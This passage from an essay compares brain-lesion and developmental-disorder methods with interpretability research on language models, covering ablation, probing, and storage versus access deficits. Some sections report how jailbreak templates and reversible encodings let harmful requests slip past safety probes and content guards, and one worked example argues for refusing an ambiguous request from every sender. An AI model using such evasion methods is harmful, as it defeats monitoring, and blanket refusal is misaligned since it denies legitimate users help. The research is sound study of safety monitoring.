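| *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* | Lesions grew only until they reached the target | Random directions, when reversing lesions | Not tested for lesions, similar pattern for steering |
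| Fridriksson and colleagues | Fine grid | Random patients, but no random errors | Not tested |
| Yang and colleagues | Fine grid, 50 random versions of each lesion | Shuffled pictures | Not tested |

The studies' findings also differ on where damage matters. Roll and colleagues found that early layers were the most necessary, and that lesions in the last 30% of the model had almost no effect. Fridriksson and colleagues found that the first five layers were relatively robust, and that errors of meaning peaked after damage to roughly layers 8 to 20. This could be because the models and tasks were different, or because deleting weights has different effects from adding noise to them.

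Guest, Caso and Cooper (2020), in *On Simulating Neural Damage in Connectionist Networks*, show how much the type of damage can matter. They rebuilt a network that names animals and man-made objects. Deleting connections impaired naming in both categories, while adding noise to the weights impaired the naming of animals more. But when they trained the network on a different set of items, deleting connections impaired the naming of man-made objects more, so the direction of the dissociation depended on the training data. In a second network that carries out routine sequences of actions, four of five types of damage had equivalent effects. A researcher therefore can't assume that the type of damage is irrelevant, or that a difference between two types reveals the system's structure.

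### A failure that no lesion caused

HM and KF had normal memories before their brain damage. A model that can't tell harmful requests from harmless ones usually never learned to during training, so it resembles a child with a developmental disorder more than an adult who has had a stroke.

Some psychologists do apply double dissociations to such children. Children with specific language impairment tend to have trouble with regular past tenses like "walked". An early study suggested that children with Williams syndrome, a genetic condition, have trouble with irregular ones like "went". The psychologist Steven Pinker called this pattern a "genetic double dissociation" and took it as support for two separate mechanisms. A larger study later found that the particular difficulty with irregular past tenses in Williams syndrome disappeared once researchers allowed for the children's delayed language.

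Thomas and Karmiloff-Smith (2002), in *Are developmental disorders like cases of adult brain damage?*, object to the inference itself because it relies on *Residual Normality*, their term for the assumption that when one part of the mind fails to develop, the rest develops normally. If the other parts adapt to the fault, the resulting mind differs from a normal one by more than the missing part.

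Face recognition in Williams syndrome illustrates the danger. People with the syndrome scored in the normal range on standard tests, so researchers described the ability as spared. Closer testing showed that they were better at recognizing faces they could identify from a single feature than faces they had to take in as a whole. People without the syndrome showed no such difference.

Thomas and Karmiloff-Smith tested how much the timing of damage matters by training a network on the past tenses of 500 artificial verbs and damaging it either before or after training. Noise added before training also continued throughout it.

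| Damage | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Connections removed to bring regular verbs down to about 90% correct | 80% | 2.5% |
| Noise added to the hidden units | No learning at a level of 0.2 | Some ability left even at 0.7 |
| Units made to respond more sharply | Little effect | Irregular verbs fall from 100% to 30% correct |

Removing connections does more damage after training than before it, because it destroys knowledge the connections already hold, whereas a network that starts with fewer connections can learn to use the ones it has. Noise does more damage during training, because the network never gets a reliable version of what it should learn. The timing also changes the pattern of errors. When the two noisy networks did about equally well on regular verbs, the one with noise during training got 69% of irregular verbs right, and the one with noise added after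 training got 79%.

In another simulation, the network had two routes, one better suited to regular verbs and the other to irregular ones. When one route was missing from the start, the other had to learn both kinds of verb, so its behavior was a misleading guide to what it does when both routes are present.

*How connectionist simulations fail to account for developmental disorders in children* (2003) disputes the objection, arguing that no developmental disorder has provided empirical evidence of a fundamentally different architecture and that the available evidence supports Residual Normality. Jackson and Coltheart offer a different defense, distinguishing the *proximal cause* of a deficit (what is wrong with the system now) from the *distal cause* (how it came to be that way). On their view, the same tests can find the proximal cause whether the distal cause was a stroke, a gene or poor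 schooling.

Undamaged systems also show dissociations. Vallesi (2014), in *How developmental dissociations can inform cognitive theories*, describes three-year-olds who sort cards by one feature, such as color, and are then told to sort by shape. They keep sorting by color, even though they show that they understand the new rule when asked about it. Vallesi warns that resource artifacts and systems without modules can mislead researchers about these dissociations too.

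The distinction between proximal and distal causes suggests a way to avoid much of the problem in a language model. The researcher can use ablation to find out how the model works when it succeeds, then compare that with the cases where it fails, without having to treat the failing model as a damaged version of a good one.

Suppose a model classifies plain film reviews correctly but mistakes sarcastic ones for praise. Ablating a sentiment direction reduces it to chance accuracy on the plain reviews, so its correct classifications depend on that direction. The researcher then checks where the sarcastic reviews fall along it. If they fall among the positive reviews, the error has already happened by that point in the model. If they fall among the negative ones, the error probably happens later. To test this, the researcher can copy the value along that direction from a plain negative review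 into a sarcastic one and see whether the classification changes.

The plain and sarcastic reviews pass through the same trained weights, so this comparison does not depend on Residual Normality. It does assume that the model judges both kinds of review by the same mechanism, which may be false. If changing the sentiment direction has no effect on verdicts about sarcastic reviews, either those verdicts depend on something else, such as words like "masterpiece", or self-repair is hiding the effect.

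The objection still applies when researchers compare two models that fail in opposite ways, as McClelland and Lupyan's networks did. To find out how such a difference arose, a developer can retrain the same initial network on different data, which has no equivalent in the study of children. But retraining a large model more than a few times is usually too expensive.

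## Is the information missing, or has the feature not been learned?

A researcher can trace how a model misreads a sarcastic review only if the text contains evidence of the sarcasm. If the whole review is "What a masterpiece", a sincere critic and a sarcastic one have written the same words, and there is no faulty step inside the model to find. Harmful and harmless requests to a chatbot can also be worded identically, so a diagnosis should start by checking whether the input contains enough information to tell them apart.

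### The limit set by the input

Suppose 100 people ask how to open a Harlow home safe without the code, all in identical words, and 30 of them are burglars. A model that answers everyone treats 70 people correctly, and a model that refuses everyone treats 30 correctly. If a model refuses at random with probability $p$, its expected accuracy is

$$0.3p + 0.7(1-p) = 0.7 - 0.4p$$

This is highest when $p$ is 0, so no rule that sees only the words can exceed 70%. When people send many different texts, the limit is

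$$\sum_x P(x)\,\max\big(q(x),\,1-q(x)\big)$$

where $P(x)$ is how often people send the text $x$, and $q(x)$ is the share of those senders who mean harm. Training can bring a model closer to this limit but not past it.

The most accurate rule isn't always the best one. If helping a burglar is five times as bad as turning away an owner, answering everyone does 150 points of harm and refusing everyone does 70. The developer should therefore have the model refuse everyone, although it would still be treating owners and burglars alike.

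Ablation cannot show whether the input lacks the information needed to tell two groups of requests apart or the model has not learned to use it. If an owner and a burglar send the same words, the model computes the same activations for both at every layer, and any ablation changes both in the same way. The model therefore refuses both groups equally often before and after the ablation. It would show the same pattern if the groups worded their requests differently but it had never learned what the difference meant. A probe cannot distinguish the two cases either, because its AUC would be about 0.5 in both.

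### Informed judges and added context

One way to separate the two causes is to give people who know the subject exactly the same input the model saw. The researcher must know the right answers from another source, because the judges could all agree and still be wrong. For example, they could all decide that the person asking about the safe is its owner and be wrong about 30 people in 100.

If the judges do much better than the model, the input contains the information. The judges need the relevant knowledge, so for the request to "ghost" a container, the judge should be a customs officer from the port where people use the term. If well-informed judges do no better than the model, the information is probably missing, although a model could in principle use cues that people overlook.

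Even good judges make mistakes, so a researcher needs to know how well one judge can be expected to do. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026), a study of comments under news articles, estimates this by picking one of a comment's human raters at random and scoring that person against the majority of the others. The result is a more realistic target for a model than 100%. It reflects differences of opinion as well as missing information, because two people can understand an insult in the same way and still disagree about whether it is toxic.

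The other test is to supply the missing context and see whether the model now draws the distinction. In the same study, the models also label replies with the earlier comment shown. That comment can change what a reply means. "They should put him down" can be a suggestion to euthanize a sick dog or, under a comment about the mayor, a call to kill him.

The kind of context that helps the model can also show whether information was missing or a feature was not learned. A model might improve on the safe question when the researcher adds that the sender is a locksmith hired by the owner. No judge could have known this from the original wording, so the information was missing. The model might also improve on the container question when the researcher adds that "ghosting" means deleting something from the customs record. An informed judge already knows this, so the improvement points to an unlearned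 feature. In both tests, the researcher should also try an irrelevant sentence of the same length, because almost any extra text can make a model slightly more or less likely to refuse.

Some benchmark makers exclude items that lack the information needed to judge them. *OOD-MMSafe* (2026) rejects items whose harm depends on a future intention that the user hasn't stated. In one rejected example, a user asks how to add a temporary door code for a cleaner, which would be harmful only if the user later used this knowledge to lock out a partner. OpenAI's intent grader, a prompted language model, instead has a middle level for unclear requests, such as a request for code to recover the user's own account that would also work on other people's.

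Sorting a model's failures with a grader like this is an easy first step. But the grader's only input is the conversation, and it may label a request unclear because it fails to recognize a term that an expert would.

### Why a failed probe does not prove absence

Once informed judges have shown that the information is in the input, the researcher can ask whether the model computes the distinction. *Excess Separability* (2026) describes a consensus that if a probe for harmfulness scores no better than chance, this shows only that harmfulness is not *linearly* decodable where the researcher looked.

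The model may encode the feature nonlinearly. For example, suppose two numbers in the activations are each +1 or −1, and a request is harmful when they differ. The harmful requests lie at (1, −1) and (−1, 1), and the harmless ones at (1, 1) and (−1, −1). No straight line separates the two groups. If all four combinations are equally common, both groups have an average of (0, 0), so subtracting one average from the other gives no direction. Yet a later layer could easily compute whether the two numbers differ.

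A researcher can check whether a linear probe failed because of its own limits by trying a probe with a hidden layer. In *Refit the Probe* (2026), a study of small models trained on tasks such as tracking brackets, a linear probe scored 0.560 in one case and a nonlinear one scored 0.525, so the linear probe's limits were not the problem. A success with the nonlinear probe would have been harder to interpret, because a more powerful probe can do more of the computation itself.

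What a probe finds can also depend on the prompt. According to *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026), asking a model to classify an input makes malicious and harmless inputs easier to separate in its activations, even when the class names are meaningless. A model may therefore compute a distinction only when its task requires it. A probe used while such a model writes an ordinary reply might miss the feature even though the model has learned it.

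The probe may also be reading the wrong token. Doda (2026), in *Before the Last Token*, studied probes that read only the last token of a prompt, as some safety monitors do. The probes learned from plain harmful and harmless requests and caught about 95% of new harmful requests in each of three models. Doda then put the same harmful requests inside jailbreak templates, which are longer texts, such as role play, meant to get around a model's refusals. Detection fell to 87% in one model, 72% in another and 64% in the third.

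To test whether the models no longer recognized the harm, Doda looked for the original request inside each prompt that the probe had missed, and could locate it in 279 cases. In all 279, the same probe gave a high score somewhere within the request. For the Llama model, the highest score within the request averaged 0.998, while the score at the last token averaged 0.174. Making the probe 16 times as wide helped little, raising detection by less than six points in two models and lowering it in the third.

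The 279 cases are weaker evidence than they seem, because the probe also gave a high score to at least one token in every harmless prompt that Doda tested. High scores within harmful requests are therefore unsurprising unless they are more common than in harmless text of the same length.

Doda's stronger evidence comes from how the activations change over the whole prompt. A simple statistical model learned typical activation sequences for plain harmful and plain harmless requests, then classified new prompts by which kind they resembled more. It caught 90% to 95% of the jailbreaks that the last-token probe had missed, and flagged only 6% to 15% of harmless but alarming-sounding prompts, compared with 23% to 36% for the probe. The earlier tokens therefore seem to carry useful information. However, Doda did not test harmless requests in the same jailbreak templates, so the method may be detecting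 the templates rather than the harm.

### Why a successful probe does not prove learning

A probe can succeed by detecting any feature that correlates with harm in its training data. In *False Sense of Security* (2025), probes for malicious inputs were more than 98% accurate on data like their training data, but accuracy fell by 15 to 99 percentage points on other datasets. A probe that had learned harmfulness should not fail so badly. Schwarz's probes had a similar problem when harmful and harmless requests shared a topic.

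A researcher can find out how much of a probe's success comes from vocabulary by training another classifier on the words alone. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) did this with XSTest, the set of prompts that includes questions about killing a computer process. The best word-based classifier had an AUC of 0.728, while probes in four model families had AUCs of 0.878 to 0.931, so the probes were using more than vocabulary. On a second dataset, the word-based classifier scored 0.640 and the probes scored 0.669 to 0.840, so the weakest probe was only slightly better than the word-based classifier.

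The difference is clearer on a test set without the easy cues. *Structured but Silent* (2026) used probes to predict which capabilities a request calls for. On the main test set, the probes were right 92.5–94.8% of the time, compared with 83–86% for classifiers that used only the text. On a deliberately deceptive set, the probes fell to 58–62% and the text classifiers to 36–39%, so the probes' lead more than doubled.

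It is also useful to compare the model with an untrained network. Belinkov (2021) notes in *Probing Classifiers* that probes can decode a significant amount of information even from random features. A network with random weights still turns different words into different activations, so a probe could learn which activations go with "bomb" and correctly classify many harmful requests, even though the network has no concept of harm.

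*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposes a way to measure how much a probe can memorize. Its *control task* gives each word a random label that stays the same wherever the word appears. The model cannot have learned these labels, so any success must come from the probe. A probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. A probe that scores 95% on the real task and 60% on the control has a selectivity of 35 points, so its result is better evidence about the model than that of a probe that scores 97% and 90%, which has a selectivity of only 7.

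Testing a probe on random labels detects memorization but not every shortcut. If harmful requests are longer than harmless ones, shuffling the labels removes the link with length as well as the link with harm. A probe that relies on length then fails on the shuffled labels and looks as if it had learned to recognize harm.

### Two content guards and 19 encodings

Zhang and colleagues asked whether a content guard that passes an encoded harmful request has failed to read it or failed to act on it. All 19 of their encodings are exactly reversible, so the encoded text still contains the whole request. A guard that can't read it therefore has the information but hasn't learned the feature needed to read it.

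The researchers tested two guards, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, on 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on matching topics. They trained probes on the plain versions and applied them to the encoded versions without retraining, because a probe retrained on encoded text could have used any difference between the harmful and harmless requests, whether or not the guard had decoded anything.

The researchers probed each guard at two tokens in each of 32 layers and took the best of the 64 scores. Because the best of 64 scores will often look good by chance, they shuffled the harmful and harmless labels 200 times, recorded the best score each time, and checked whether the real best score was unusually high by comparison. By this test, the probe seemed to detect harmful content under 17 of the 19 encodings in Llama Guard and 12 in WildGuard. The table shows how many encodings remain after each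 further control.

| Control | Llama Guard 3 | WildGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | 17 | 12 |
| Labels shuffled only among requests of similar length | 6 | 7 |
| Score also well above that on unreadable encodings | 4 | 4 |
| Probe also tested only on new requests | 3 | 4 |

The first row must be wrong if a guard cannot read what its underlying language model cannot. Zhang and colleagues asked each underlying model to write out the decoded requests. Llama Guard's model failed completely on 12 of the encodings and WildGuard's on 14, which leaves seven that Llama Guard could plausibly read and five that WildGuard could. At least 10 of Llama Guard's 17 apparent successes and 7 of WildGuard's 12 were therefore false.

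Length explained most of them. The harmful requests averaged 86 characters and the harmless ones 74, and every encoding preserved this difference. Length alone separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.654. Shuffling labels only among requests of similar length preserves the link between label and length, so a probe can pass only by using something other than length.

For the next control, Zhang and colleagues took the probe's average score on the unreadable encodings, added two standard deviations, and required the probe to exceed that baseline on the other encodings. This removed the most striking finding of their first analysis, in which Llama Guard had appeared to represent the harm in 77% of requests written in one cipher while blocking none of them. Its underlying model could not decode that cipher at all. They warn that a high probe score with no blocking is typical of a false positive.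 It is also the result that a researcher looking for an unread representation would most like to find.

The last control tested whether the probe relied on memorized requests. The encoded requests were the same 200 that the probe was trained on in plain form. With thousands of numbers per activation and only 200 examples, a probe can learn each request individually. It could then label the encoded version correctly by matching it to the original, without detecting harm. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained the probe on half of the plain requests and tested it on encoded versions of the other half, repeating this for 200 random splits. The highest AUC fell from 0.985 to 0.845.

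Training on half as many requests would lower the score anyway. To separate the two effects, they also tested each probe on encoded versions of the requests it had trained on. Scores on these were 0.15 to 0.24 higher in seven pairings of a guard with an encoding that changes only the surface of the text, but less than 0.05 higher under the unreadable encodings. This makes sense because a probe can recognize a familiar request only if some information about it remains in the guard's activations. It also explains why the baseline from unreadable encodings had not revealed the problem.

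When an encoding failed any of these controls, Zhang and colleagues report the guard's representation as *unmeasured* rather than absent, because the guard might represent the content nonlinearly, or at a layer or token they didn't read. After the last control, 16 of the 19 encodings were unmeasured for Llama Guard and 15 for WildGuard. For the ciphers, the best evidence that the feature hasn't been learned is that the underlying model can't write out the request. This evidence is indirect, because the guards have had further training and can't be asked to decode anything themselves.

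The guards' verdicts also needed a control, because the encoded requests came with a sentence naming the encoding. Under one encoding, WildGuard blocked 25 of the 100 harmful requests, but it blocked 44 of the harmless ones when they came in plain text with the same sentence. The researchers excluded this case because they couldn't tell from WildGuard's verdicts whether it had read the harmful requests.

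Under one encoding that leaves the words largely readable, Llama Guard let through 17 of 100 harmful requests and WildGuard let through 29. The researchers count about 8 of Llama Guard's misses and 7 of WildGuard's as cases where the guard had represented the harm. But a quarter of harmless requests also exceed the threshold used for this count, so about 4 of the 17 and 7 of the 29 would exceed it even if the guards had represented no harm in any of them. This leaves some evidence that Llama Guard represented harm without using it in its verdict, and no evidence that WildGuard did.

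A model that can't read a request may refuse it, which looks like good judgment if the researcher tests only harmful requests. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave four chat models encoded versions of harmful and harmless requests. Under one encoding, a Mistral model refused all 100 requests of each kind and could not decode any of them. Under a different encoding, a Llama model refused 99 of each kind, but it could decode most of those requests. In plain text, it had refused 92 harmful requests and only 10 harmless ones. Mistral failed to read the requests, while Llama must have failed at a later step. Asking a model to restate a request is a simple way to separate these two failures when refusal rates are nearly identical.

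### A model that may have lost its knowledge

A negative probe result is more convincing when the same probe succeeds on a similar model. Malik, Devan and Mehra (2026) had such a comparison in *Capability-Stratified Degradation in Ternary Language Models*. They compressed a small language model by restricting most of its weights to three values, then gave it some further training to recover. On MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, the compressed model got 22.97% right, below the 25% expected from guessing. It answered "A" to 98.6% of the questions.

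An answer pattern like that could hide a lot of knowledge, just as a patient who always points to the first picture may well know the right one. Malik and colleagues therefore trained a probe on 8,000 practice questions to predict the correct answer from the last layer's activations, then tested it on all 14,042 test questions. The probe was right 43.76% of the time with the original model, 26.68% with the compressed model, and 26.19% with the compressed model after fine-tuning. They had first checked the probe on artificial data, where it found the answer every time if the data contained it in linear form and did no better than chance if the answer was absent.

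The paper concludes that the knowledge is largely gone, not just hidden by a bad answering habit. The artificial data show that the probe works as intended, but not that the last layer is the right place to look. By the last layer, a model's next word is mostly determined. The probe's accuracy on the original model was almost the same as that model's own score of 44.72%, so the probe may just have been reading the letter the model was about to give. If a model is about to answer "A" to nearly everything, its last layer might contain little else, even if an earlier layer still has the correct answer. Probing earlier layers would help show whether the knowledge is still there.

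Fine-tuning provides better evidence of a real loss. It cut the share of "A" answers from 98.6% to 48%, but accuracy rose only to 24.31%. If the habit of answering "A" had been hiding the knowledge, weakening that habit should have raised accuracy more. The model could still learn, since separate training on film review sentiment raised its accuracy on that task from 61.9% to 89.8%.

The size of the loss also depends on the scoring method. When Malik and colleagues compared the probabilities the models gave to the full text of each answer, the original model scored only 27.0% on MMLU and the compressed one 27.3%. On that measure, the original showed almost no knowledge that compression could have removed. They also tried only one amount of recovery training, so more might have restored some of the knowledge.

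### How many examples does the repair take?

Fine-tuning can be a diagnostic test. If a model already has a feature and only needs to learn when to use it, a few examples may be enough. If it has to learn the feature from scratch, it should need many more.

The dockside slang shows why. Suppose there are 20 slang terms for smuggling, and each training example contains one of them at random. A model that knows none of the terms needs to see them all, which takes about 72 examples on average. A model that understands the terms but treats smuggling as harmless needs only to learn that it should refuse, and one good example could be enough to settle that. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, use similar reasoning to distinguish *eliciting* an ability that a model already has from *teaching* it a new one. They propose to measure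 what a model absorbs from $n$ training examples as

$$\text{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta_{i-1}; x_i, y_i) \;-\; n\,L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*)$$

The first term adds up how surprising each correct label was to the model just before it trained on that example. The second is how surprising the same number of new labels would be to the finished model. Suppose a model starts by guessing between "harmful" and "harmless", so that each label carries one bit of surprise. If it guesses on the first 5 examples and then gets everything right, it has absorbed about 5 bits, compared with about 200 if it guesses on the first 200. If the labels are unpredictable, as they would be for the question about the safe if half the senders were burglars, new labels stay just as surprising after training, and the expected difference between the two terms is zero. A model that lacks the necessary information might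 memorize its training examples, but it would not improve on new ones.

Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026), in *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*, compared how quickly a model learns facts with and without latent knowledge of them. They trained a Llama model to give the official code for each of 800 medical terms. Before training, they sampled 50 answers for each term and counted the model as having latent knowledge of the code if at least one answer was right. The model learned the codes it had latent knowledge of after an average of 2.9 passes through the training data, compared with 11.4 for the rest. After 20 passes, it knew 98.4% of the first group and 69.7% of the second.

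The gap is large, but the model learned most of the unfamiliar codes too, so no particular number of passes separates the two groups. A better test is whether training on some items improves performance on others. If training on examples with 10 of the slang terms leads a model to refuse requests that use the other 10, it must already have known something about those. In a second experiment with arbitrary codes, Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi found that the model began to answer correctly on only 5.8% of withheld codes during training, and these were more often codes for which it had latent knowledge.

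A fast repair may also be superficial. In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) trained a model to respond to harmful requests with a fixed refusal. It learned this within about 100 training steps, but it learned to respond with an unrelated fixed sentence just as quickly. The learning curves cover only harmful requests, so they do not show whether the model used the sentence selectively or had started to use it everywhere. Researchers who use speed of repair as a diagnosis should therefore measure false alarms as well as hits. In further experiments, models trained on fixed refusals lost much of their safety after more training on harmless instructions.

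The type of example can matter as much as the number. Researchers have seen this in *unlearning*, training meant to remove knowledge from a model. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) reports that training on sentences of the same form about other people or things can bring back forgotten facts, while sentences about the right subjects in a different form may not. In a small artificial network, *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) found that even training on unrelated material could restore what the researchers had erased. Better performance after a few examples therefore does not show that they taught the model anything about the subject.

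The accessibility of knowledge is still a useful guide to how quickly a model can recover it. *Measure, Don't Optimize* (2026) scored unlearned models on how accessible the supposedly forgotten knowledge was in their activations. Models with higher scores needed fewer training steps to recover the knowledge (rank correlation −0.70).

Learning speed also depends on the size of the model, the training settings and the difficulty of the material, so 50 examples might be many in one experiment and few in another. The researcher can allow for this by teaching the same model an invented slang term that cannot have been in its earlier training data. If "ghosting" takes about as many examples as the invented term, the model probably hadn't learned anything useful about it before. If "ghosting" takes far fewer, and the model still answers harmless questions that use the word, the model had probably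 already learned some of the relevant information.

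## How have lost and inaccessible knowledge been separated in patients?

Neuropsychologists also have to ask whether a patient who fails a test of knowledge still has that knowledge. Suppose a woman who has had a stroke hears "trowel" and points to a picture of a rake. She may no longer know what a trowel is, or she may know but be unable to retrieve that knowledge when she hears the word. In 1979, Warrington and Shallice proposed a way to distinguish a *storage* deficit, in which damage has degraded the knowledge itself, from an *access* deficit, in which the knowledge survives but the patient can't reliably retrieve it.

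A single answer is weak evidence of whether a patient has lost a piece of knowledge or can't access it. Someone who knows nothing about trowels will still pick the right picture out of four a quarter of the time by guessing, and either deficit can produce a wrong answer. Researchers therefore look for patterns over many trials, and five criteria for telling the deficits apart grew out of the 1979 proposal.

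### Five criteria

A patient who has lost her knowledge of a word should fail on it every time, whereas a patient whose retrieval is unreliable may fail on "trowel" on Monday and get it right on Thursday. Suppose a patient is tested on the same 100 words on both days and fails on 40 each time. If she has lost 40 words, she should fail on the same 40 both times, apart from lucky guesses. If her failures on the two days are independent, only about 16 words will be failed both times.

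Word frequency matters because people strengthen their knowledge of common words by using them often. A damaged store should therefore lose "trowel" before "spoon". A retrieval problem would not obviously spare common words, so a patient with an access deficit should do about equally well on rare and common words.

Priming means giving the patient a hint, such as a related word or the first sounds of the answer. A hint can help a patient reach knowledge they still have, but it can't restore lost knowledge. Clinicians still use this idea. *The semantic storage loss score* (2020) describes a measure for people with degenerative brain disease, based on pictures that a patient can't name even after hearing the first two sounds of the word ("os" for "ostrich"). The measure also tests consistency by checking whether the patient fails to match the same word to its picture.

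A slower rate of presentation should help a patient retrieve inaccessible words but not lost ones. The theory is that retrieving one word leaves the system briefly unable to respond normally, and a longer pause between trials gives it time to recover.

The last criterion is depth of knowledge. As a store degrades, details should disappear before general facts, so a patient may know that a canary is an animal but not that it is yellow. In an access deficit, a patient who reaches the knowledge at all should get the details too. However, questions about details are usually harder, so failing only those questions could be a resource artifact.

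### Do the criteria presuppose a theory?

Rapp and Caramazza (1993), in *On the distinction between deficits of access and deficits of storage*, objected that any such criterion depends on a theory of what storage and access are. They thought the distinction could be useful, but argued that researchers could evaluate it only within a theory, whereas others had claimed that it did not depend on any particular theory. They also found the reported evidence "far from compelling".

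The consistency and frequency criteria both depend on a theory of how knowledge is stored and retrieved. The consistency criterion assumes that whatever blocks retrieval varies from moment to moment. But if each word has its own route to its meaning, and a stroke has cut the route for "trowel", the patient will fail on "trowel" every time even though the knowledge is intact. Conversely, if a stored meaning has lost half its connections, the patient might answer correctly on some days and not on others. The frequency criterion assumes that using a word strengthens the stored knowledge. If use strengthens the route instead, an access deficit will also spare common words.

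A later study, *Semantic Dementia Shows both Storage and Access Disorders of Semantic Memory* (2014), has the same problem. It describes three patients with semantic dementia, a degenerative disease that erodes knowledge of words and objects. They consistently failed on certain items, which suggests loss. They still knew other items, but named far fewer of them when the researchers showed each picture for 20 milliseconds instead of 300. The drop was larger than in a comparison group with Alzheimer's disease. The researchers took this as a sign of an additional access disorder. However, the patients might have needed a longer look at these pictures because their stored knowledge of the items was weakened, in which case they had one disorder at two levels of severity.

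### Replies from simulated damage

One way to answer Rapp and Caramazza is to specify a theory and check whether the criteria follow from it. Stephen Gotts and David Plaut did this in 2002 with a network that included *synaptic depression*, the temporary weakening of connections between brain cells after use. They proposed that chemical signals normally limit this weakening. When they simulated damage to these signals, the network behaved like a patient with an access deficit. It did worse when related words came in quick succession, and its errors were inconsistent. When they damaged the connections that held the knowledge, its errors were more consistent and it did better on common words, as in a storage deficit.

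As an invented example of why the pause matters, suppose that retrieving a word cuts the strength of its connections from 1 to 0.6, and that they regain half of the lost strength every second. Their strength is 0.8 after one second and almost 0.99 after five. A patient who needs a strength of 0.9 to answer correctly will therefore fail with a one-second pause and succeed with a five-second pause. In the intact system, retrieval might cut the strength only to 0.95, so the length of the pause would make no difference.

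The simulation gives the criteria a rationale, but that rationale comes from a particular theory, which supports Rapp and Caramazza's main point. The simulation also changes the meaning of "access", because an access deficit in the network is a temporary weakening of the connections that hold the knowledge, not a failure of a separate retrieval mechanism.

More recent work has largely replaced the distinction between access and storage with one between *control* and *representation*. Control means selecting the knowledge that a task needs. Patients with *semantic aphasia*, which usually follows a stroke, have trouble with this. They can match "salt" with "pepper", a strong association, but often fail to match it with "sugar". Hoffman, McClelland and Lambon Ralph (2018), in *Concepts, Control, and Context*, built a network in which a control mechanism boosts weak associations like that between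 "salt" and "sugar". Damaging only the representations closely reproduced the deficits of semantic dementia, and damaging only the control mechanism closely reproduced those of semantic aphasia.

*Disorders of representation and control in semantic cognition* (2015) notes that semantic aphasia resembles the classical access deficit in several ways, including inconsistent performance and a strong response to cues. However, these patients tend to succeed and fail on the same items whether a test uses words or pictures, and become inconsistent when two tests make different demands on control. An examiner who compared word and picture versions of the same test might therefore wrongly diagnose a loss of knowledge.

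### Two ways for access to fail

Thompson, Robson and colleagues (2015), in *Varieties of semantic 'access' deficit in Wernicke's aphasia and semantic aphasia*, compared 13 patients with semantic aphasia and eight with Wernicke's aphasia. Earlier studies had mostly used single patients or small groups chosen because their performance declined with repetition. Thompson and colleagues did not select for this decline, so they could find out how common it was.

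In each trial, a patient heard a word or saw a picture and pointed to the match among four related objects, such as four tools. The next trial used the same set, so the object that had been the right answer became a wrong one. Testing every object in the set made one cycle, and each set had four cycles. The last cycle of one set came before the first cycle of the next, with a break between them, which separated the effect of repetition from that of growing tired over the session.

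The patients with semantic aphasia started well but had got worse by the fourth cycle. Those with Wernicke's aphasia started badly, improved in the second cycle, and then declined at the same rate as the semantic aphasia group. The groups differed significantly only in the first cycle. Neither pattern looks like lost knowledge, which should be missing in every cycle. The scans also suggest that the knowledge was not lost, since the area that shrinks in semantic dementia was undamaged in every patient scanned.

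Thompson and colleagues explain the results with two access problems. In Wernicke's aphasia, the input at first fails to activate the right concept, and repetition helps. In semantic aphasia, the input activates the concept, but the patient has trouble choosing it over competitors that were recently correct. The early improvement occurred with pictures as well as words, so the problem in Wernicke's aphasia is probably not confined to processing speech. The later decline depended less on the diagnosis than on where the damage was. In both groups, it was linked to damage to the left prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, which 12 of the 21 patients had.

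Two of the background tests also meet the crossover condition for the group averages, calculated here from the individual scores:

| Test | Semantic aphasia | Wernicke's aphasia |
|---|---|---|
| Match a spoken word to one of ten pictures (maximum 64) | 50.9 | 26.0 |
| Choose which of two pictures goes with a third (maximum 52) | 38.7 | 46.5 |

A single "access strength" can't explain both rows, so "access deficit" is not one diagnosis.

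The results mostly fit the frequency criterion. Patients with storage deficits do much better on common words in a synonym test, but none of the three patients with Wernicke's aphasia who took it did significantly better on them. Only two of the 13 with semantic aphasia showed a significant effect of frequency, and one of those did better on *rare* words. Thompson and colleagues suggest that common words may need more control because people use them in more varied contexts. If so, the other patients may have shown no frequency effect because their better-established knowledge of common words was offset by the extra control those words require, which is not the reason the original criterion assumed.

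### Recognizing a face without knowing it

Striking evidence of inaccessible knowledge comes from *prosopagnosia*, the inability to recognize familiar faces. People who develop it after brain damage can still recognize a friend by voice or name. Since the 1980s, researchers have found that some of them show *covert recognition*, meaning that they respond differently to familiar faces than to unfamiliar ones, even when they say they don't recognize the familiar faces. For instance, familiar faces may make them sweat slightly more, which researchers measure through the skin's electrical conductance.

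Farah's *Visual Agnosia* (2004) describes three other kinds of evidence. Some patients learn to pair a famous face with its true name faster than with a false one, such as "Harrison Ford" for Robert Redford. One patient was quicker to judge whether two photographs matched when the faces were familiar. In another experiment, a patient sorted printed names into actors and politicians while ignoring a face beside each name. A politician's face slowed his response to an actor's name, although he was very poor at sorting the faces.

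The oldest explanation is that the face recognition system still works but has lost its connection to the systems needed for awareness. De Haan, Bauer and Greve proposed a model of this kind in 1992. In a milder version, the connection is only partly lost. Burton, Young and colleagues, in *Understanding covert recognition* (1991), simulated a system in which units that recognize faces send signals to units that represent particular people. Changing one set of connections was enough to reproduce the priming and interference found in patient PH. The face units were intact, but too little of their activity reached the person units for overt recognition.

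*Dissociated overt and covert recognition as an emergent property* (Farah, O'Reilly and Vecera, 1993) places the damage in the visual system itself. Farah and colleagues trained a network to link patterns representing faces to patterns representing facts about people, and those to patterns representing names. Activity could flow from faces to names or back. They then damaged the part that processed faces and tested the network directly and indirectly.

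The network still passed the indirect tests when damage had left its naming and sorting by occupation poor or even at chance. It relearned true pairs of faces and names faster than new ones, its visual units settled into a stable pattern sooner for familiar faces, and faces still influenced its judgments about names. The network had no component for awareness, so a disconnection from awareness cannot explain these results.

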